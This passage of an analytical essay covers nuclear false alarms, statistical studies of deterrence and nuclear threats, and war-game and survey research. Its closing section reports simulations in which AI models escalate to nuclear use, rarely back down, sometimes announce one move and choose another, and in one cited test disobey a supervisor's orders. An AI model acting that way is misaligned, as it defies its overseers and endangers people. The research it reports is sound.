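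A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. As a safety check, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message to confirm that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and never showed an attack.

Engineers installed a program to catch the error, and NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find its source. On 6 June the fault returned, the program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

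NORAD then changed the format of the test message. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor reports first "under most conditions". Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system kept failing after 1980 without setting off alerts, which suggests the new rule helped.

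### Soviet and Russian alarms

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new warning satellites wrongly reported the launch of one American missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at the monitoring centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later said that he had not been certain. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) quotes his reasoning that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

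The alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, so relations with Washington were very poor. Petrov could not wait for a second source, because ground radars would have detected the missiles only much later in their flight. The public account depends heavily on his recollections and those of his former commander. It does not establish what the general staff would have done if he had reported an attack. His superiors might also have doubted a strike by five missiles, or waited for radar confirmation.

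In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators. They tracked the rocket until it was clear that it was heading away from Russia.

President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the military command. This is the only one of these alarms known to have reached a head of state while still in progress. Yeltsin was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to appear in control, so his account may be exaggerated. Even if it is accurate, activating the briefcase only connected him to the commanders, and he would still have had to order a launch.

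### The Indian missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew about 124 kilometres into the country and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. India said two days later that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch. In August its air force dismissed three officers for not following standard procedures.

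Pakistan's air force tracked the missile but could not tell what it carried. The missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, which left no time for an American-style conference. India did not use the military hotline to warn Pakistan. Pakistan's restraint was easier because a single unarmed missile had landed in open country at a quiet time. If the accident had happened on 10 May 2025, when India was attacking Pakistani air bases, Pakistan would almost certainly have mistaken the missile for part of the attack.

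### Able Archer 83

A military exercise can also cause a false alarm, since it involves many of the same preparations as an attack. In November 1983, shortly before the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The KGB had been watching for signs of a Western first strike since 1981. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB in 1981 and led the Soviet Union by 1983, had called this watch the agency's main objective.

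The alarmed view rests partly on a secret 1990 review by an American intelligence advisory board. The board concluded that Washington had perhaps unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015). During the Able Archer exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Germany, recommended against raising the American alert in response, and the board credited such decisions more to instinct than to good intelligence. In 2018 the National Security Archive published Soviet documents in which senior figures expressed varying degrees of fear that an exercise might hide a first strike. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, accepts the alarmed view and adds that Western leaders did not realise at the time how seriously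 Moscow took the danger.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles disputes that Soviet leaders thought they were about to be attacked during Able Archer, NATO's 1983 exercise. Drawing on the archives of former Soviet allies, he finds that Warsaw Pact intelligence services knew it was an exercise, having followed earlier ones, and that the KGB's programme for detecting a first strike was still far from complete. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a deputy chief of the general staff in 1983, later said he did not remember the exercise by name.

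Andropov's orders show that he feared a first strike at some point, but he may not have mistaken this exercise for one. The Soviets could have raised the readiness of some aircraft as a precaution. The evidence is stronger for a serious Soviet fear of war in the early 1980s than for a plan to strike first that November. The general staff's orders and records of the Politburo's discussions from that week could settle the question.

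### Safeguards or luck

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan argues that accidents are bound to happen in organisations that run complex systems under time pressure. Extra safety devices make the systems harder to understand and can cause failures of their own, as NORAD's test message did. Organisations also learn badly from accidents because they prefer to blame an operator or a part. Brown told Carter in November 1979 that new rules for test computers had made a repeat impossible. He was right about test computers, but seven months later a different fault produced a similar alarm.

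Chatham House's 2014 review, *Too Close for Comfort*, examined thirteen near misses and found that on several occasions individuals had prevented disaster by using their own judgement, often against orders or procedure. The Pentagon officer who did not make the required call in October 1979 is a minor example. Like Sagan, the review concludes that forces kept ready to fire at short notice create the danger, and that people cannot be relied on to contain it every time.

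Sceptics answer that the checks worked. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was not close to nuclear war in June 1980, because the staff correctly judged that the computer's data were false. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, says he knows of no alarm in which anyone asked a president to consider launching. He supports keeping land-based missiles, which critics of launch on warning often want to take off alert or scrap, but the senators' figures support his claim for the years up to 1980.

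One way to decide between these views is to count the independent checks that remained between each alarm and a launch order. In November 1979 and June 1980 there were several: the satellites and radars detected nothing, the displays made little sense, and nobody had involved the president. Those two alarms support the sceptics' view. There were probably fewer checks in September 1983, and Soviet standing orders and logs from that night would show how many. Bennett points out that most known close calls are American because the United States has declassified more documents than any other country. The sceptics' best evidence therefore comes from the country with some of the best equipment.

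Sagan's argument also depends on whether several checks could fail together. He suggested that the alarms might have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Such an overlap was plausible. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in training on 15 March 1980, and that the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers quickly ended the threat assessment conference that followed. If the launches had come eleven weeks later, during the chip failure, the satellites would have detected real missiles while the screens falsely showed 200.

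### Alarms during a crisis

Nobody expected a nuclear attack on the days of the 1979–80 false alarms. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, suggests that this helped officers doubt the warning of November 1979. US–Soviet relations were considerably worse by June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and officers still recognised that month's alarm as false within minutes. But the United States and the Soviet Union were not in a military confrontation on either date.

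On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. According to Sagan, they had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that could have contradicted the report were not operating, and the office that normally told the operators about passing satellites was busy with crisis work. NORAD learned that the report was false when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

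Bennett lists two other false warnings from crises. After Soviet authorities arrested Oleg Penkovsky, a spy for the West, in October 1962, someone sent the coded signal he was supposed to use to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. In October 1973, during the American nuclear alert over the Middle East, an alarm went off by mistake at a B-52 base. Neither led to an attack, and three cases are too few to establish a pattern. Bennett argues that in a crisis, safeguards are generally weaker, decisions are faster and people are more likely to believe a warning. The same conditions were present when the crew of the submarine B-59 came close to using a nuclear torpedo.

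The chance that a warning is real depends heavily on the setting. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a false warning of a mass attack appears on one day in 200, and a real attack always produces a warning. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, a warning has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being real. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1%, the same warning is real about two times in three. If a second set of sensors that would miss only 1% of real attacks detects nothing, the chance that the crisis warning is real falls to about 2%. In calm times an officer is usually right to doubt a warning, but in a crisis his judgment depends mostly on a second source, which was missing at Moorestown.

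One side can also mistake the other's precautions for signs of an attack. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the false alarm of November 1979 was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might put their own forces on alert, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule this out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

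## Statistical comparisons across many disputes

Political scientists compare large numbers of disputes statistically to find out whether nuclear-armed states usually fight less than other states or get their way more often. A history of the Cuban missile crisis can show why Kennedy put off an air strike, but it can't answer these questions. Since there have been no nuclear exchanges to compare, researchers look at how often wars, smaller clashes and concessions occurred when one side, both sides or neither had nuclear weapons.

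### How the studies work

The researcher first chooses what each row of the data will represent. Often it is a pair of states, called a dyad, in a particular year, so India and Pakistan in 1999 are one row and India and Pakistan in 2000 are another. In other studies, each row is a crisis or a single threat. For each row, the researcher then records which states had nuclear weapons and codes an outcome, such as whether a war began or whether the target of a threat complied.

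A regression model estimates how the chance of that outcome changes with nuclear possession while other recorded factors, called controls, stay the same. Typical controls are conventional strength, distance and what was at stake. The model cannot adjust for factors that nobody has measured. Controls matter because nuclear-armed states are unusual. India and Pakistan, for example, had fought three wars before their 1998 tests, and a raw comparison might attribute their rivalry to nuclear weapons when the rivalry was one of the reasons for building them.

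Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A result that misses this standard does not prove that nuclear weapons made no difference, because even a large effect can miss it when there are few cases.

### Protecting an ally under threat

*What Makes Deterrence Work* (Huth and Russett, 1984) examines 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state openly threatened another and a third state, the defender, tried to deter the attack. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the threatened state, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. Success was not associated with whether the defender had nuclear weapons or a formal alliance with the threatened state, with the overall strategic balance, or with the defender's firmness in earlier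 crises.

No state had nuclear weapons for more than half of the period, so the nuclear result comes from only some of the 54 cases. Judging which cases were successes was also difficult. Huth and Russett admit that nobody can say definitively whether an attacker held back mainly because of the defender's threat, though they were satisfied that this was largely true of the successes they counted.

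Huth and Russett's result on alliances suggests a larger problem with studying only crises. They cite a 1982 paper by Siverson and Tennefoss, which found that minor powers allied with a major power were less likely to be threatened. An alliance may therefore deter most potential attackers before a crisis begins. Those that make a threat anyway have already discounted the alliance, so it appears useless in a study of crises. The same could be true of nuclear weapons. Huth and Russett's finding is evidence about immediate deterrence, and general deterrence could be working well without showing up in their data.

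### Whether two nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight

Studies of all pairs of states, including those with no crisis, come closer to testing general deterrence. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that war was much less likely when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one had them. It also found signs of the stability-instability paradox, with nuclear-armed states taking more risks in minor disputes.

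According to Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Rauchhaus's main result implied that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. When they reran the analysis with his data and code, they found that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. Nuclear pairs were also not significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict, once the model accounted for how often they had fought before acquiring the bomb.

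The historical record is too short to support a figure like 2.7 million. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and even if all 36 had existed since 1945, they would have accumulated only about 2,900 pair-years. Suppose an ordinary pair of states fights one war every 2,000 years, a rate invented for illustration. At that rate, the nuclear pairs would be expected to have fought about 1.5 wars by now, with a 23% chance of having fought none. A rate 2.7 million times lower would mean one war every 5.4 billion years. Models of rare events are prone to such extremes because, when a group has had no wars, the data place no lower limit on its estimated rate.

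The same arithmetic limits Bell and Miller's result. So few wars would be expected that a record of none, or of one if the Kargil fighting counts, is consistent with a strong deterrent effect, a weak one or none. Their result removes the statistical evidence that nuclear weapons keep nuclear-armed states from fighting each other, but it does not show that the weapons fail to do so. Bell and Miller point to other reasons for the peace, including the high cost of conventional war between great powers and the distance between most nuclear-armed states. They accept that nuclear weapons might still deter particular kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

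### When only one side has the bomb

Pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons are much more common, so the evidence on them is less thin. Bell and Miller found that these pairs had more low-level conflict than other pairs, but not more war. They think the most likely explanation is that states take on wider interests after acquiring nuclear weapons and start disputes with countries they had never fought before. They found no sign that such states regularly rely on the weapons for protection while attacking stronger opponents that had previously deterred them.

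*Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023), a reanalysis published in the same journal, challenges this finding. Bell and Miller had included every pair of states, among them many that could hardly fight each other. They had also pooled all pairs and years into one model, which risks mistaking lasting differences between pairs for an effect of nuclear weapons. The evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive became much weaker when those differences were handled in other ways. Nuclear-armed states were also less likely to be the targets of military disputes, and this result held up well.

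That is evidence of deterrence, but it doesn't restore Rauchhaus's finding, because it concerns how often other states start disputes with a nuclear-armed state, not whether two nuclear-armed states go to war. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) had already found that, in crises from 1945 to 2000, opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. The two studies used different data, and together they make a reasonable case that nuclear weapons protect their owners from some attacks.

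Rivals may also fight in ways that the usual data sets miss. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, blame the mixed results of earlier work on its neglect of indirect conflict, in which states fight through others rather than directly. After adding a measure of it, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. Fear of nuclear war might have led these rivals to fight through others. But several nuclear-armed states are also great powers with clients around the world, and might have fought this way even without nuclear weapons.

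### How violence at the start of a crisis affects what follows

Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, divided each of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 into three moves: the challenger's opening act, the defender's response and the challenger's reply. They coded each move as violent or non-violent, then tested whether the effect of one move on the next depended on factors such as military spending, alliances, democracy and the stakes.

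The data supported five of the eighteen hypotheses that Beardsley and colleagues tested. A defender was more likely to answer a non-violent challenge without violence if the challenger spent heavily on its armed forces or had many allies. Beardsley and colleagues think that restraint by a strong state doesn't look like weakness. Restraint was also more often mutual when the responding state had a patron with many other allies, since such a patron would not want to be dragged into a war. A challenger with a good human rights record was more inclined to match a defender's restraint.

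Their result on stakes was the opposite of their prediction. States more readily answered violence with violence when the stakes were low, perhaps because neither side expected the fighting to spread. They were more reluctant to do so when their opponent faced grave damage or a threat to its existence. In 36 crises, including the firing across the India–Pakistan border in 2014, all three moves were violent even though the states involved saw little threat to themselves. Beardsley and colleagues infer that a state is unlikely to shock an opponent into backing down by using force over something minor. They call the finding speculative, and their explanation needs testing on other data because they devised it after seeing the result.

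The study does not include nuclear possession as a variable, so it can't show whether nuclear weapons encouraged restraint. It does suggest that a state's opening move and its apparent stake in the dispute affect escalation, and these effects could easily be mistaken for the effect of its arsenal.

### Whether threats from nuclear-armed states succeed more often

The first large studies of nuclear weapons and bargaining seemed to show that having the weapons was an advantage. In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail against opponents without nuclear weapons, and that such crises were shorter. According to Downes and Glaser, the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had the bomb.

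Beardsley and Asal used the International Crisis Behavior data set, which records crises of every kind and who won them. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of its crises contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and Moscow denounced the operation. The data set counts this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither government had demanded anything of the other. It also doesn't separate victories won by threats from those won by fighting.

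In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each case, a state demanded a change and threatened force, either in words or by moving troops. States made some of these threats jointly, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in about fifty of those pairs. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as a success only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

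| Comparison | Nuclear-armed challengers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all threats | 20% | 32% |
| Success rate when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
| Estimated chance of success after controls | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Challenger mobilised or made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

Nuclear-armed challengers did worse in every comparison of success, but the gap between 29% and 41% is not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that nuclear weapons weaken a threat. It does make it unlikely that they give challengers a large advantage, at least among the threats that states actually made. Sechser and Fuhrmann got similar results when they counted warheads, compared the two sides' arsenals, or accepted partial compliance and limited fighting as success. The last row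 of the table is also evidence against the idea that nuclear weapons make challengers bolder once a dispute begins.

The ten successful demands by nuclear-armed states come from only seven crises. Three of the ten are a single joint demand by the United States, Britain and France in 1994 that the Bosnian Serbs withdraw heavy artillery from Sarajevo. Some of the coding can also be disputed. The Soviet demand for talks with China in 1969 counts as a failure because fighting came before the talks, and counting it as a success would raise the success rate from 20% to 22%. A few such changes would not show a clear advantage for nuclear-armed states.

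Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, thought the data themselves must be faulty. In a reply on the blog The Duck of Minerva (Kroenig 2013), he complained that hardly anything in them predicted success and that the significant results mostly favoured weaker states. In the comments, he added that the challenger's nuclear weapons had a significant negative effect in 10 of 29 models. A commenter suggested that weak states avoid crises unless the odds favour them, which would make them look unusually successful. Kroenig answered that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own tests had ruled this out. His objection is a reason to check the coding, but the results could be surprising and still be correct.

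### Whether the larger arsenal wins

Kroenig's rival theory is that a larger arsenal reduces what its owner expects to lose in a nuclear war, so the owner can accept a higher risk of war and wait for the other side to give in. Halving the expected loss may only raise the tolerable risk from about 1% to 2%. That increase hardly matters to an attacker who thinks retaliation is likely, but in a standoff it might determine who backs down first.

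In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) tested the theory on 52 dyads from 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional strength and for which states got into nuclear crises. CNAS (2014), an American think tank, noted that his findings and those of Sechser and Fuhrmann could both be right. Nuclear weapons might be poor tools of coercion in general, but a larger arsenal might still help in a crisis between two nuclear powers, where the risk of nuclear use is higher.

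That reconciliation depends on Kroenig's result, which is fragile. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, point out that the 52 observations are 26 pairs counted twice, once from each side. If the United States defeats the Soviet Union in one row, the matching row cannot record a Soviet victory. Kroenig tried to allow for this by grouping the paired rows, but a coding error produced 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting the error raised the probability of getting a result this strong by chance from 0.3% to 3.9%. A further correction for the small sample raised it to 7.2%, above the usual 5% threshold.

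Higgins and colleagues also dispute individual entries. Kroenig's data include France in the Berlin crisis of 1961, before it had a usable arsenal, and Israel in the war of June 1967, when the CIA believed it had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig changed the 1969 Sino-Soviet crisis from a stalemate to a Soviet victory, citing only Kissinger's memoirs. For India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2001, estimates of the two arsenals overlap so much that nobody can be sure which was larger. Higgins and colleagues calculated that if each of their revisions had a 5% chance of being right, Kroenig's finding would no longer be statistically significant, even at the looser 10% level.

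A more basic problem is that the side with more nuclear weapons almost always had stronger conventional forces too. The only exceptions were the crises over Angola and Afghanistan, so it is very hard to separate the effect of a larger nuclear arsenal from that of stronger conventional forces using these data.

In most of their models, however, states with second-strike capability, meaning an arsenal that could survive an attack, were more likely to win. This fits Waltz's view that an arsenal's ability to survive matters more than its size. But the result comes from the same 26 pairs, and Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

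### Having the bomb and threatening to use it

Most of these studies measure whether a state has nuclear weapons, not whether it threatened to use them. Downes and Glaser checked the coded cases against their own definition of a nuclear compellent threat. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, six of fifty challenger-target pairs with a nuclear-armed challenger (12%) involved such a threat. The share was 6% in Beardsley and Asal's data and 17% in Kroenig's.

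Some scholars consider this unimportant. The American official Paul Nitze argued in 1956 that the mere existence of atomic weapons would affect all future wars, and on that view every demand by a nuclear-armed state is an implicit nuclear threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann included all threats by such states to test this idea, and found no support for it. Trager and colleagues compare such a state to a traffic officer whose holstered gun probably has little to do with why drivers follow her directions. Bosnian Serb commanders in 1994, for example, had little reason to expect a nuclear attack over some artillery.

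Possession is a better measure for general deterrence, which needs no specific threat. For compellence, there are very few nuclear threats to analyse. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, three of the six pairs with a nuclear threat are counted as successes (50%), compared with 7 of the other 44 (16%). But two of the three are Britain and France at Suez, which withdrew mainly because of American economic pressure. Recoding them as failures cuts the rate to 17%. With only six cases, the coding of one episode can determine whether nuclear threats appear to work well or make no difference.

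### Targets that give way before anyone threatens them

A selection effect can also hide successes. Suppose a nuclear-armed state wants something from each of 100 targets. Sixty give way before it makes any threat, so no crisis enters the data. The other 40 are the most stubborn, and only eight of them give way after a threat. The observed success rate is 20%, although 68 of the 100 targets yielded. Compare a state without nuclear weapons whose demands rarely frighten anyone in advance:

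| | Nuclear-armed state | State without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 100 |
| Give way before a threat | 60 | 10 |
| Receive a threat | 40 | 90 |
| Give way after the threat | 8 | 29 |
| Observed success rate | 20% | 32% |
| Total that gave way | 68 | 39 |

The success rates in this invented example match Sechser and Fuhrmann's raw rates, but the nuclear-armed state gets its way far more often. Anderson, Debs and Monteiro (2019) argue in *General Nuclear Compellence* that new nuclear states do something similar in reality, winning concessions outside crises without threatening anyone. Most of the paper's historical examples, however, are concessions by allies.

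Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for selection by checking whether nuclear-armed states had picked harder disputes. They found that 51% of demands from nuclear-armed challengers concerned territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72% of demands from other challengers, so by this measure nuclear-armed states had not picked harder disputes. The measure is crude, because a demand to remove nuclear missiles would count as low-stakes. Several demands from nuclear-armed states also failed even though the target could have complied without giving up much, as when North Korea refused to release the crew of the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968. Sechser and Fuhrmann then analysed high-stakes and low-stakes disputes separately and found no consistent nuclear advantage in either.

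Their third test was a model that jointly estimated the chance that a state would make a threat and the chance that the threat would succeed. The results barely changed. They also found that nuclear-armed states were not more likely than others to make threats, but this does not rule out the example above, in which the nuclear-armed state makes fewer threats. The joint model is stronger evidence, but it relies on inferences about how targets that never received a threat would have responded to one.

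Selection can also make a larger arsenal look like a disadvantage. Fanlo and Sukin argued in 2023, according to Downes and Glaser, that a weakly armed state usually stays in a nuclear crisis only if it cares a great deal about the outcome, whereas a strongly armed state can get involved over something minor. The weaker side is then more determined, so its threats are more believable.

Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge that a definitive test would randomly give nuclear weapons to some challengers while keeping the stakes the same, which nobody can do with real states.

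## War games, surveys and simulations with AI models

Researchers can also study nuclear threats using imaginary states. In a war game, players act as governments in an invented crisis. In a survey experiment, people read versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as who would carry out a nuclear threat, whereas historical crises never differ in only one detail. Researchers assign the versions at random, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail. The drawback of both methods is that participants have nothing at stake.

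### American officials playing at nuclear war

Senior US officials took part in many Cold War games that included a possible nuclear war. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) studied the declassified records and found that players decided against launching nuclear attacks. They wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, worried about their reputations, and thought conventional weapons would work better.

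The first motive is deterrence, and the third is ordinary military judgement. Concern for reputation may reflect the nuclear taboo, since even players who don't object to nuclear weapons can fear condemnation.

These games were not controlled experiments, so the records show what players said in crises where the enemy could retaliate, but not what the same players would have done if it couldn't. As its title suggests, *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of 1950s games at the RAND Corporation, also raises the possibility that players acted on moral views without voicing them. Tannenwald's method of separating motives by reading what officials said may miss such views.

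### Whether the public would approve of a nuclear strike

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to test whether Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable. They found only a weak aversion, and people's answers depended mostly on how militarily useful the weapons would be.

Sagan and Valentino (2017) posed a much starker choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. They asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran that resembled President Truman's situation in 1945. The United States could continue a ground war that would kill 20,000 of its soldiers, or use nuclear weapons against civilians. The strike would kill 100,000 Iranians in one version and two million in another. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan reported that 60% approved of the strike in the first version and almost 60% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

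In the scenario, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Sagan told Washington Monthly that he would not apply the findings directly to North Korea, which has them. The magazine also pointed out that the scenario's Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no advice, whereas in a real crisis many experts and officials would probably speak out against a strike.

Foreign opinion may restrain a government more than its own public does. Schwartz (2024) tested part of this idea in the United States and India. Respondents read about a nuclear strike on Iran or on a terrorist group's buried weapons laboratory, carried out by a randomly assigned country. They were no less supportive when an allied or partner country used the weapon than when their own did. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, he wrote in Lawfare. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. The foreign countries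 were also all friendly, so the result doesn't show how people would react to a strike by a rival.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations on the Iran scenario. It concludes that there is no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that much depends on context and the individual.

The war games and surveys suggest that fear of retaliation restrains nuclear use more than the taboo does. Officials named retaliation as a reason to hold back, and many members of the public approved of nuclear use when retaliation was impossible. This evidence is indirect, because the officials and the public were answering different questions. A better test would give Iran a nuclear arsenal in one version of the story but not in the other. The surveys are better evidence against a strong taboo among ordinary Americans than among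 presidents and generals, since other studies have found large gaps between elites and the public in their support for nuclear use.

### A threat from Putin or from a computer

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) comes closer to testing whether nuclear threats make people back down. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack.

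The automated threat is an extreme form of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Putin might shrink from a suicidal order, but a computer would not. Schwartz and Horowitz asked three groups in Britain how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and whether Britain should join the attack anyway:

| Group | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for attacking |
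|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation: 20% strongly opposed attacking, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024, with milder wording | Higher with automation | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About nine points lower with automation |

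Automation made the members of Parliament more cautious without making them think nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. Another possibility is that they thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

Some respondents read a vaguer nuclear threat, which was less credible and less effective than the two explicit ones. So the form of a threat can change how willing people are to resist it. But every version contained a nuclear threat, so the study can't show how much caution came from the threat itself and how much from the prospect of war with Russia. Many people were also ready to defy Putin, with 42% to 47% of the first group supporting an attack, depending on the version.

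Respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, whereas a real government would have to convince its opponent that the automatic system existed and was switched on. The first group thought automation made an accidental launch over thirteen percentage points more likely, which is a serious danger for both the state making the threat and its target.

### AI models in command

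Researchers have also replaced the human players with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, though peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a later test by Xu and colleagues, in which models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

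*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed simulation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models played six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The two imaginary countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with 1,944 and 347 nuclear warheads.

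On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intended action and chose their actual one, which could be different. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Both moved at the same time, and a nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The first figure may be somewhat too high because it counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, two of which only threaten cities. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and the other two were lesser actions by GPT-5.2 that accidents escalated.

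The models rarely gave way. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes, and after 27% of the 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal, and the mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to where they had started.

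Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but these figures mostly measure compellence, or whether threats made opponents back down. If a state threatens to retaliate against further escalation and its opponent stays at the same level, the threat may have worked, but Payne's measure counts it as a failure. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often failed to back them up, so the 27% largely reflects how opponents responded to that one model.

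### How the rules rewarded escalation

Payne's scoring gave territory to whichever side had chosen the more aggressive action. A threat against cities earned its full value only after one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. The game ended as soon as the territorial balance moved far enough, so a state could win with a devastating strike before its victim had another turn to retaliate. This removed much of the danger that second-strike capability is supposed to create.

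The instructions also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, Payne told players that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, he told them that backing down would drive away allies. These instructions made the loss from holding back very large, while the simulation did little to represent the loss from retaliation. Under those conditions, the deterrence inequality predicts frequent nuclear use.

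The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules do not explain everything. Claude often threatened cities but never chose to attack them. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. With a deadline approaching, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios in which they appeared, which also included threats to the survival of the state.

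### Tests with other and newer models

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 76 crisis scenarios and 75 scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. In the crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time.

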